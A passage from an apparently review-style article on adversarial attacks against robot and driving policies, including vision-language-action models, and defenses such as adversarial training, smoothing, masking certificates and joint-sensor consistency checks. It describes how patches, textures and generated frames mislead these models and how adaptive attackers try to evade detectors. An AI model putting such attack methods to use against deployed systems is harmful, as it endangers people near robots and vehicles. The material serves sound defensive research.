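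The fix worked less well on π0.5, a larger model, which succeeded about half the time with or without the fix. When it failed, it usually chose the wrong color. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already left the model poor at telling colors apart.

Training on random changes worked against the spotlight, although training on random noise does little against pixel perturbations. This is probably because the attacker has only six numbers to choose for the spotlight. Random sampling can cover six dimensions fairly well, but not the tens of thousands of values in an image.

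### Adversarial training for end-to-end driving

Many driving networks contain several modules trained together. UniAD, for example, has modules for tracking other road users, mapping the road, predicting motion, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning a path. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as the first adversarial training for such networks.

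One adversarial training method perturbs the signals that pass between a driving system's modules as well as the camera images. Every perturbation aims to raise the total error of all the modules, because perturbations aimed at each module's own error could work against one another. The method also adjusts how much each module counts, so that no module improves at the expense of the rest. Training started from already trained networks to save time, but three passes through the data still took three days for UniAD.

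They tested UniAD and another network, VAD, on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The table shows the average distance in meters between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

| Network | Training | No attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Ordinary | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD | Adversarial, ordinary form | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
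| UniAD | Adversarial, by module | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD | Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD | Adversarial, ordinary form | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| VAD | Adversarial, by module | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, the method removed about half of the damage from the gradient attack but added 0.2 meters to the error on clean images. For VAD, the defended network's error on clean images was larger than the undefended network's error under the gradient attack. The paper's text reports an improvement of 0.58 meters for VAD, but its table shows no improvement over ordinary training larger than 0.11 meters.

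The defended VAD also did better under the gradient attack than on clean images. A strong attack should not improve driving, so this one, with only five steps, was probably too weak to test VAD properly.

The researchers also ran both networks in a closed loop in CARLA, with one universal perturbation added to the images. Without the defense, UniAD's driving score fell only from 39.4 to 37.9, so the defense had little to recover. With it, the score was 38.9. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6 without the defense. With it, the score was 35.4 according to the paper's table but 26.9 according to its text, so it's unclear whether the defense recovered most of the loss or almost none of it.

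### Protecting the image encoder of a VLA

Retraining all seven billion weights of OpenVLA on attacked images would be expensive. Xu and colleagues, whose patch disrupts the encoder's output, retrained only the image encoder. They used the original encoder, E₀, as the teacher:

$$\min_E\;\tfrac12\|E(o)-E_0(o)\|^2+\tfrac12\|E(o')-E_0(o)\|^2$$

Here o is a clean image and o′ is the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean images unchanged, so the rest of the model still works without retraining. The second term trains the encoder to produce the same output when the patch is present. The formula doesn't include any demonstrated actions.

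The training program improves the patch by one small step for each batch of images and replaces it with random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder trains on many different patches. Sometimes the patch covers an important object, such as a cup. The encoder then has to represent an object that is hidden in the image, and Xu and colleagues concede that this could make the encoder worse.

On the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the retrained encoder almost eliminated the harm from random patches. Retraining cut OpenVLA's average failure rate with a random patch from 46.7 to 27.2 percent, close to the retrained model's 26.8 percent without a patch. Most runs still failed with optimized patches. The failure rate fell from 100 to 65.8 percent with Xu and colleagues' own patch, and from 97.4 to 78.3 percent with a UADA patch, which pushes actions toward the far end of their range. On the Long tasks,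 97.4 percent of runs still failed with the UADA patch.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argue that the encoder also has to keep the policy's attention on the relevant parts of the image. They designed a patch that draws the model's attention away from the gripper and the target object and onto the patch when the model produces an action. Their defense, SARF, again retrains only the encoder and uses the original model as the teacher. It adds one penalty when the patch changes which parts of the image the action depends on, and another when the patch changes how the features of relevant objects relate to one another.

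*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, compares the two defenses on OpenVLA. The table gives success rates in percent. "Embedding patch" is Xu and colleagues' attack, and "attention patch" is the new one.

| Tasks | Defense | No patch | Embedding patch | Attention patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Goal | Xu and colleagues | 77.2 | 60.4 | 2.8 |
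| Goal | SARF | 79.0 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| Long | None | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Long | Xu and colleagues | 51.0 | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| Long | SARF | 53.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 |

Xu and colleagues' defense gave almost no protection against the attention patch, although both patches disturb the encoder's output. SARF worked against both and barely reduced performance on clean images. But the same laboratory designed the attention patch, SARF and this comparison, so an independent test against other attacks would be stronger evidence than these figures.

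On a real PiPER arm, SARF raised the average success rate under a printed attention patch from 23 to 65 percent, with 100 trials per condition.

### Reusing a defense on another task

To avoid repeating this training for each specialized model, Zhang, Yang and colleagues subtract the encoder's original weights from its retrained weights and add the difference to the encoder of a model specialized for other tasks. They tested this on OpenVLA-OFT with a patch in each of its two camera views. Adding a difference learned on the Spatial tasks raised success on the Long tasks from 10.0 to 68.6 percent.

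Averaging the differences from the Spatial and Object tasks worked less well, with 62.0 percent success. The two differences point in almost unrelated directions, so their average is about a quarter shorter than either typically is. Scaling it up to the mean length of the two differences raised success to 79.4 percent, close to the 85.2 percent from training on the Long tasks themselves. Doubling its original length instead reduced success under attack to 54.4 percent and success without a patch to 76.8 percent.

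This transfer suggests that much of the defense consists of learning to ignore one kind of patch, whatever the robot is doing. The defense also fails against a different kind of patch, which fits this explanation.

On a PiPER arm running π0, printed embedding patches reduced average success over four tasks from 68.0 to 20.3 percent. Defensive training on each task raised success with the patches present to 48.5 percent, and the transferred defense raised it to 45.8 percent. Each result comes from 100 trials per task. The paper gives no real-robot results for a random patch. It also gives none for the defended policies without a patch, so the trials don't show whether the defense lowers success in ordinary use.

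### Attackers who know about the defense

A patch made for the original model is a transfer attack on the defended one, so part of the apparent protection may be poor transfer. To check this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues optimized new patches against each defended version of OpenVLA-OFT for 50,000 steps, as before. These are the success rates in percent with patches in both camera views.

| Tasks | Defense | Patches made for the original | Patches made for the defended model |
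|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Goal | Xu and colleagues | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Goal | Transferred | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| Long | None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Long | Xu and colleagues | 85.2 | 43.8 |
| Long | Transferred | 79.4 | 46.6 |

In the retest with new patches, the attackers knew the defended weights but kept the old objective. Most of the protection survived on the Goal tasks, but more than half of the gain from Xu and colleagues' defense disappeared on the Long tasks. The retest did not include SARF. The attention patch defeated Xu and colleagues' defense on OpenVLA even though the patch was optimized for the undefended model, so an attacker who knew of the defense could switch methods.

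Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed three attacks against their defended driving networks. Each adds noise between the modules, as the networks' training does, which gives the attacker more power than any access to the camera would. The most harmful attack aims all the noise at the planned path. The defense reduced UniAD's error under that attack by 3.49 meters, or 58 percent, to about 2.5 meters. That is still more than twice the undefended network's error on clean images. Watanabe and colleagues left attackers who adapt to the robot's behavior for later work.

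### Limiting how fast the output can change

A proved bound would hold against every attacker within the budget, including one who knew the defense. Wu and colleagues derive one from the policy's Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the observation that caused it:

$$L=\sup_{s\neq s'}\frac{D(\pi(s),\pi(s'))}{d(s,s')}$$

Here d is the distance between two observations, and D is the distance between the policy's outputs for them. For a stochastic policy, which picks its action at random according to a set of probabilities, D ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical for both observations, to 1, when no action is possible under both.

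For the earlier linear policy, L is about 21 if d is the largest change to any input. Multiplying L by the budget of 0.03 gives 0.64, the worst shift in the policy's action. For a linear policy, limiting L and training on the worst image therefore both reduce this shift.

The theorem bounds Θ, the largest drop in expected reward that the adversary can cause:

$$\Theta(\pi)\le\alpha L\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha=\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \text{ for a stochastic policy}$$

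R_max is the highest reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. An altered observation changes the action probabilities by at most Lε, and a bad action can reduce future reward by at most R_max/(1 − γ). The attacker can alter the observation at every step, so summing over the discounted steps gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, α is 10,000, but the total reward can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only when Lε is below 0.01.

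This is a severe limit for camera images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no two images differ by more than 1 at any pixel. If the policy must always reach left for one image and right for another, D is 1 for that pair, so L is at least 1 and the bound is at least 10,000ε. With a budget of 8/255, the bound is at least about 314, however the engineers trained the policy, while the largest possible loss is 100. A local version of L, which compares only observations within the budget of each other, could be much smaller, but Wu and colleagues consider it intractable to compute for every state.

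Policies that output one definite action have a different α, which depends on how abruptly the reward and the next state can change with the action. The bound can be tighter if small errors have small effects, but a small error can make a gripper miss the edge of a cup instead of catching it.

Wu and colleagues limit L during training by restricting the size of the weights in each layer. The product of the layers' limits is an upper bound on L, and the training loss includes a penalty whenever this product exceeds a chosen value. The bound is loose because the input that one layer amplifies most may not produce the output that the next layer amplifies most.

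They tested the method on simulated walking and balancing tasks. The policies received a short list of state readings, such as joint angles, instead of images, and the demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows average rewards. The budget was 0.03, except for CartPole, where it was 0.10.

| Task | Policy | No noise | Random noise | Worst attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
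| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,340 | 2,087 | 889 |
| Hopper | Limited | 3,330 | 2,647 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D | Ordinary | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 |
| Walker2D | Limited | 4,370 | 4,368 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,399 | 5,244 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | Limited | 5,313 | 5,313 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | Ordinary | 483 | 480 | 186 |
| CartPole | Limited | 473 | 474 | 207 |

Random noise took away almost none of the ordinary Walker2D policy's reward, but an adversary trained to change the policy's actions as much as possible cut it by two-thirds. Limiting L helped on every task, most clearly on Humanoid, although the rewards under attack varied widely between runs.

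The experiment measured the improvement, but the theorem doesn't imply it. For CartPole, the chosen constant was 10, so Lε was 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's upper bound on the loss would be at least 100 times the highest possible reward. An attacker stronger than those in the experiment might still do much more damage.

### What the policy loses on ordinary images

The wall example also explains why adversarial training tends to make a policy less responsive to real differences between scenes as well as to false ones. The training pulls every weight toward zero about equally, including the weights that the policy uses to locate a cup. A useful weight remains nonzero only if it improves accuracy by more than it helps the attacker.

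The defenses worsened performance on unaltered observations by widely varying amounts. Limiting L reduced rewards without noise by about 2 percent or less. Retraining OpenVLA's encoder raised its average failure rate without a patch by about 1.5 percentage points. The transferred defense lowered π0's success on the Long tasks from 81.0 to 75.8 percent, a drop only about twice its standard error with 500 runs of each version. The driving networks got much worse, with error on clean images rising by 19 percent for UniAD and 48 percent for VAD.

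Robustness training can also improve performance under ordinary conditions. In the task with the red and blue balls, SmolVLA did better in ordinary light when its training images varied in brightness and saturation. It had only 240 demonstrations to learn from, and the altered images may have served as extra examples.

The experiment with color makes the small losses in performance on LIBERO hard to interpret. When SmolVLA stopped using color, its success on the Object tasks didn't fall, but its success with the real balls fell by 30 points. Retraining an encoder to ignore patches could likewise weaken its response to real labels, signs or screens, and a benchmark would not reveal this if its tasks don't depend on reading them.

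## Can an attack be caught, or its effect bounded, while the policy runs?

An operator can protect a trained policy without retraining it by adding software that compares the camera image with other evidence, tests how much an action depends on any one part of the view, or limits what the motors do. Each approach has reduced the harm from some attacks, but all have gaps that an attacker could use.

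### Comparing the image with the robot's joints

A patch can change where a VLA seems to see the robot's arm, but not what the joint sensors measure. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Jiahao Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses this difference to detect patches.

Their software first works out where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image, using the joint readings, a 3D model of the arm and the camera's known position. It then looks for the arm in the vectors that the VLA's image encoder computes for each square of the image. From clean recordings, it has learned what these vectors are usually like for the arm and for the background. Each square k gets a score

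$$R_k=D_B(z_k)-D_R(z_k)$$

where z_k is the square's vector, and D_B and D_R are its squared distances from a typical background vector and a typical robot vector, allowing for their normal spread. A high score means that the square looks like part of the robot. The software converts the scores into weights w_k that add up to 1 and computes

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,d_k^2}$$

where d_k is the distance from square k to the nearest square where the arm should be. If all the weight lies where the joint readings place the arm, D is zero. If half of it lies on a patch ten squares away, D is about 7. The alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose so that random noise patches would trigger it less than 5 percent of the time.

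On single frames from LIBERO, the software detected 97.8 percent of attacks for OpenVLA and 93.8 percent for π0, with false alarms on 1.7 and 0.9 percent of clean frames. At a rate of 1.7 percent, an attack-free run with 300 checks would have about five false alarms, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would often stop when there was no attack.

Jiahao Wang and colleagues keep the robot moving instead. After an alarm, the software finds the squares outside the arm's expected position that contribute most to D. It blocks them one at a time inside the encoder until D falls below the threshold or the software reaches a limit. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 100 runs per group.

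| Model | Image | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Clean | 68 | 68 |
| OpenVLA | UADA patch | 0 | 64 |
| OpenVLA | Second robot arm | 4 | 60 |
| π0 | Clean | 92 | 92 |
| π0 | Patch that hides the arm's features | 21 | 89 |
| π0 | Second robot arm | 45 | 83 |

The "second robot arm" is a natural-looking arm added to the image. Its effect on OpenVLA supports the earlier suggestion that arm-like patches work because the policy misidentifies them as its own arm. But the experiment didn't include an equally large picture of something else for comparison, so some of the harm may come from clutter.

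A real WidowX arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defense, it succeeded in 16 of 20 attacked trials, and the alarm went off in all 20. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for the real arm. In simulation, the alarm also tended to go off when the camera was turned a few degrees, because the software expected the arm in the wrong place. That warning is useful, but the alarm alone doesn't distinguish an attack from a knocked camera.

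The researchers call their method lightweight but don't report how much delay it adds. Before an alarm, the check mostly reuses vectors that the encoder has already computed. After an alarm, it computes gradients for 16 noisy copies of the image and runs the encoder again for each square it blocks, so the delay is probably longest during an attack.

The researchers acknowledge that the check misses attacks that change where the policy sees the cup but not where it sees the arm, because D stays low. The check also relies on the joint readings, which an attacker might be able to falsify with a signal aimed at the sensors.

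### Falling confidence as a warning

An older defense for openpilot uses the network's own uncertainty as evidence of an attack. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) found that openpilot's confidence in its lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the stained road patch described earlier, but stayed fairly steady on clean roads.

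Their software therefore treats low confidence as a warning. It estimates how uncertain each lane line is by running a network 20 times with different parts randomly switched off and measuring how much the outputs differ. It then steers by the more certain line, falls back on the most confident of the last seven frames, and brakes.

In a driving simulator, the patch moved the car 0.8 to 1.2 meters sideways with the original openpilot and 0.1 to 0.4 meters with the defense, a reduction of 55 to 91 percent. A car that moves 0.4 meters sideways stays in its lane on a highway but would reach the line on the local roads in *Dirty Road Can Attack*.

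The system processes about 20 frames per second, so the estimate adds little delay. But the seven stored frames cover only 0.35 seconds, and a car at 20 meters per second takes 1.8 seconds to cross a 36-meter patch. Jiao and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates, so it isn't clear how often the car would brake for a harmless stain.

### Smoothing a single action

Engineers can also prove a limit on an attack's effect without detecting the attack. One way is randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and combines the answers. The standard version for classifiers, described in *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026), returns the class the network picks most often.

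For an action, the natural choice is the average. Suppose the steering command is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and p is its average over copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the attacker's change to the image has a Euclidean length of at most B, the new average lies between

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+B/\sigma\big)$$

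where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for any network because the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the altered one. If p is 0.5 and B is a quarter of σ, the average stays between 0.40 and 0.60. If B equals σ, it can be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.84.

This protection is weak for camera images. An 84-by-84-pixel color image contains 21,168 numbers. If an attacker changes each by 0.03, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the total change has a length of about 4.4. Keeping the steering between 0.40 and 0.60 under that change would require a σ of about 17, which is enough noise to make the image useless to any policy. With σ at 0.25, the same steering limits hold only for changes that average about a ninth of one 8-bit brightness step per number.

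Averaging can also cause a failure by itself if the noisy copies produce a mixture of left and right turns, as in the earlier example of a box in the road. Each smoothed action takes many runs of the network. Xia and colleagues smooth the image encoder's features instead of the final output, so that one guarantee can serve several tasks, but they developed the method for image-and-text models, not robots.

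### From one frame to a whole run

Guarantees for individual frames don't give a useful guarantee for a whole run. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that if the guarantee fails for even one frame, the per-frame guarantees no longer give a useful bound on the total reward. If the guarantee had a 99 percent chance of holding for each of 300 frames, independently of the others, it would hold for all of them in only about 5 percent of runs.

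Even if every frame passes, small permitted errors that all point the same way can still add up over the run.

The attacker can also react to what has happened so far. The perturbation then depends on the noise in earlier frames, so the proof for a single image no longer applies.

Kumar and colleagues therefore prove a bound for the whole run. Their policy adds fresh noise to each observation, and the attacker has one budget for all the frames together:

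$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\varepsilon_t\|^2}\le B$$

Here ε_t is the perturbation at step t. If a run succeeds with probability p when nobody interferes, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

With p = 0.95 and B equal to σ, the bound is about 74 percent. The attacker can divide the budget B among frames in any way, but an attacker who alters 100 frames equally can change each by only a tenth of B. The policy runs once per step as usual. The extra work is the 10,000 episodes that the researchers ran beforehand to estimate performance without an attack.

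The tests used agents trained by reinforcement learning in simple games. In pole balancing and a single round of Pong (about 100 steps), the guaranteed reward was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under a real attack. The guarantee did not scale to a full game of Pong, so long robot tasks would probably be difficult too.

The theorem covers any yes-or-no fact about a run, not just its reward. If researchers had a measure of the range of human behavior, they could use the theorem to bound the probability that an attack pushes a policy outside that range.

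### Covering part of the view

A patch changes some pixels too much for smoothing to help, but it leaves most of the image unchanged. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a defense that covers parts of the view, adapted from a method for image classifiers.

CertVLA uses a fixed set of square masks, placed so that any patch up to a chosen size lies completely under at least one of them. For example, masks 75 pixels wide that start every 38 pixels cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

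The software masks position i and runs the policy, which gives an action sequence A_i. It keeps that mask in place and adds a second one at each position j in turn, which gives the sequences A_ij. One of the second masks must hide the patch, but the software can't identify which one, so it accepts A_i only if every A_ij is close to it. An accepted A_i must therefore be close to the sequence computed without any influence from the patch.

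For a classifier, "close" can mean the same label. Robot actions vary continuously, and covering a cup normally changes them more than covering an empty corner does. Lu and colleagues therefore divide each difference by a normal value for that pair of masks:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}}$$

Here d is the average difference between the two sequences, relative to the range of each action number. Q_ij is the value that d stays below in 95 percent of clean cases. (A tiny constant added to Q_ij prevents division by zero.)

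They then set one tolerance using whole runs without an attack. Each run gets the score

$$S=\max_q\,\min_i\,\max_j\; z_{q,i,j}$$

where q counts the moments at which the policy chooses a new action sequence. S is the smallest tolerance at which the run would have passed every check. The researchers sort these scores and pick a tolerance that a new clean run will meet with probability at least 1 − α, provided it resembles the calibration runs. In their main experiments α is 0.5, so with 99 calibration runs the tolerance would be the 50th lowest score. A smaller α lets more runs pass, but it also lets accepted actions differ more from the patch-free ones.

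### What the certificate guarantees

A run that passes every check gets a certificate, which guarantees that each action sequence the robot started was within tolerance of one the policy would have chosen at that moment with the patch hidden. This holds for any pattern on the patch, even if the attacker knows the defense or moves the patch between decisions.

The guarantee requires the altered pixels to form one connected area that fits inside the permitted square in each camera image. Several experiments with different settings used a limit of 38 by 38 pixels, which is too small for the 50-by-50-pixel patch of Xu and colleagues. The guarantee does not cover perturbations of the whole image.

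The certificate doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task, because a policy with two parts of its view covered may act badly. Lu and colleagues can prove success only by assuming that every run within tolerance succeeds. This assumption is especially questionable when the attack is a texture on the object the robot has to grasp, because the mask that removes the texture also hides the object.

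In the table, "success" is the percentage of attacked LIBERO runs in which the defended robot completed its task. "Certified success" counts only completed runs that also passed every check.

| Attack | Model | Success | Certified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | OpenVLA, retrained | 94.0 | 82.5 |
| Patch | OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Patch | π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 |
| Patch | π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 |
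| Texture | OpenVLA, retrained | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| Texture | OpenVLA-OFT | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Texture | π0 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| Texture | π0.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

The certified figures apply only to the attacks in these experiments. A different patch might cause more runs to fail a check, which would lower the figures.

These figures are also surprisingly high. With α at 0.5, only about half of new clean runs should pass if they resemble the calibration runs and few scores are tied, but 94 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's runs both passed and succeeded under a patch attack. The calibration runs may have been harder in some way, or many scores may have been tied.

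The result for OpenVLA is partly due to retraining on masked images. In Taowen Wang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary model succeeded only 76.5 percent of the time without a patch.

On a real Piper arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with the patch, and six with both the patch and the defense. Three of those six successes were certified. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance.

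The defense has to run the policy many times for each decision. With 64 masks, one of the set sizes tested, it needs at least 66 runs, and as many as 4,161 if no action passes. At 0.1 seconds per run, the time Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy needs, one decision would take from 6.6 seconds to about seven minutes. Processing several masked images at once on a graphics card would shorten this, but even 6.6 seconds is far too slow for real-time control.

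### Limits on what the robot may do

Other protections act on the motion itself. A controller can cap the speed, reject movements that would hit something, or let a person take over.

A speed limit gives people more time to respond to an attack. The students in Jin and colleagues' study took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds on average to notice one, and in that time an arm limited to 5 centimeters per second could move 9 to 32 centimeters. That distance might be acceptable in a warehouse, but not inside a patient. A limit on each step also doesn't stop errors in the same direction from adding up, which is how the stained patch succeeded despite openpilot's steering limit.

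A collision check that uses the attacked camera to locate objects can be wrong in the same way as the policy, just as the Toyota's lane departure warning relied on the false lane lines. Joint readings and a stored map of the table are harder to falsify, but they don't include a cup that someone has just put down.

These limits mostly prevent actions that would be dangerous in any scene, such as very fast movements or driving the arm into the table. They do little against actions that are wrong only in some scenes. Cars sometimes need to steer 12 degrees left, so a fixed limit has to allow it, even at a right-hand bend, where it is wrong. A robot told to pick up a red ball can pick up a blue one instead without exceeding a speed limit or hitting anything.

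A limit can catch such an action only if the limit changes with the scene, which requires reliable evidence about the scene from another source. On a road, a map and satellite positioning could show that the next bend goes right.

A person watching the real scene also has that evidence, if they know the task. The control software could call an operator whenever a check fails, as Cohen and colleagues' imitator passes uncertain decisions to its demonstrator. But with CertVLA's α = 0.5, the operator might have to step in at least once in half of all attack-free runs.

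### Which defenses faced an informed attacker?

Jiahao Wang and colleagues tested their joint check against two attackers who adapted to it. Both used variants of the UADA patch against OpenVLA on the LIBERO Spatial tasks. One kept the vectors for the arm close to normal, and the other knew the detector and tried to keep D low. When the attackers gave evasion little weight, both patches still worked, but the detector caught the one aimed at lowering D. When they gave evasion more weight, the patches did little more harm than random noise.

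That is encouraging, but UADA patches already tend to resemble robot arms. An attack designed from the start to change where the policy sees the target object might not involve the same trade-off.

Jiao and colleagues did not test their defense against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could try to bend the detected lane lines while keeping the network's confidence high.

Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents and found them much more robust than the theorem guarantees. They couldn't tell whether the guarantee was too low or the attack was too weak.

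CertVLA's proof covers informed attackers, but its main experiments used existing kinds of patches and textures, so they don't measure how often an informed attacker could make a check fail. When no action passes, the robot carries out the one with the lowest disagreement found so far, without a guarantee.

### Realistic changes to the scene

Many defenses assume that the attacker changes pixels slightly without changing what the image shows. Sun, Liu and colleagues argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) that some defenses look strong only because such attacks don't change the image's content, such as whether it shows a pedestrian. Their attack, SHIFT, replaces camera frames with realistic generated ones.

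A diffusion model first learns to predict the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During the attack, the gradient of the agent's value estimate steers its output toward frames that make the agent choose a bad action. A second network keeps the frames realistic. One version, SHIFT-O, stays close to the real scene but can remove a pedestrian from a crosswalk. The other, SHIFT-I, shows a consistent but imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

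The attacked agents were trained by reinforcement learning, not by copying people. The attacker had access to the policy, its defenses and the true state of the scene at every step.

In a driving simulator, an undefended agent earned a reward of 40.3 without an attack. When SHIFT-I altered every frame, agents with five defenses earned between 0.6 and 6.2. Under SHIFT-O, they earned between 0.9 and 20.8, and the two that use a diffusion model to clean up their observations did best. The comparison doesn't include the defended agents' rewards without an attack, so the defenses may have caused part of the drop.

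In the game Freeway, an agent with one of the two diffusion-based defenses earned a reward between 28.5 and 30.8 under ordinary attacks that changed each pixel by at most 15/255. SHIFT-O reduced its reward to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6. Sun and colleagues say that SHIFT lowers rewards by more than half, but it doesn't always. When SHIFT-O altered only a quarter of the frames, an agent with the other defense still earned 31.0, compared with 34.1 for an undefended agent that wasn't attacked.

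Both versions of SHIFT leave clues. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish from one frame to the next, and SHIFT-I's false frames drift so far from the real scene that a single true frame would expose the attack.

If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the image, a person who saw only that image would probably drive on too. An ideal imitator would do the same, so training a policy to copy people more accurately wouldn't prevent the collision. CertVLA's masks wouldn't necessarily help, even if the erased area fit inside the permitted square, because masking that area also hides the pedestrian. The missing information has to come from another source, such as radar or a second camera that the attacker doesn't control. On a robot arm, the joint check might expose a false arm position, but it wouldn't reveal that a cup had been erased from the image.
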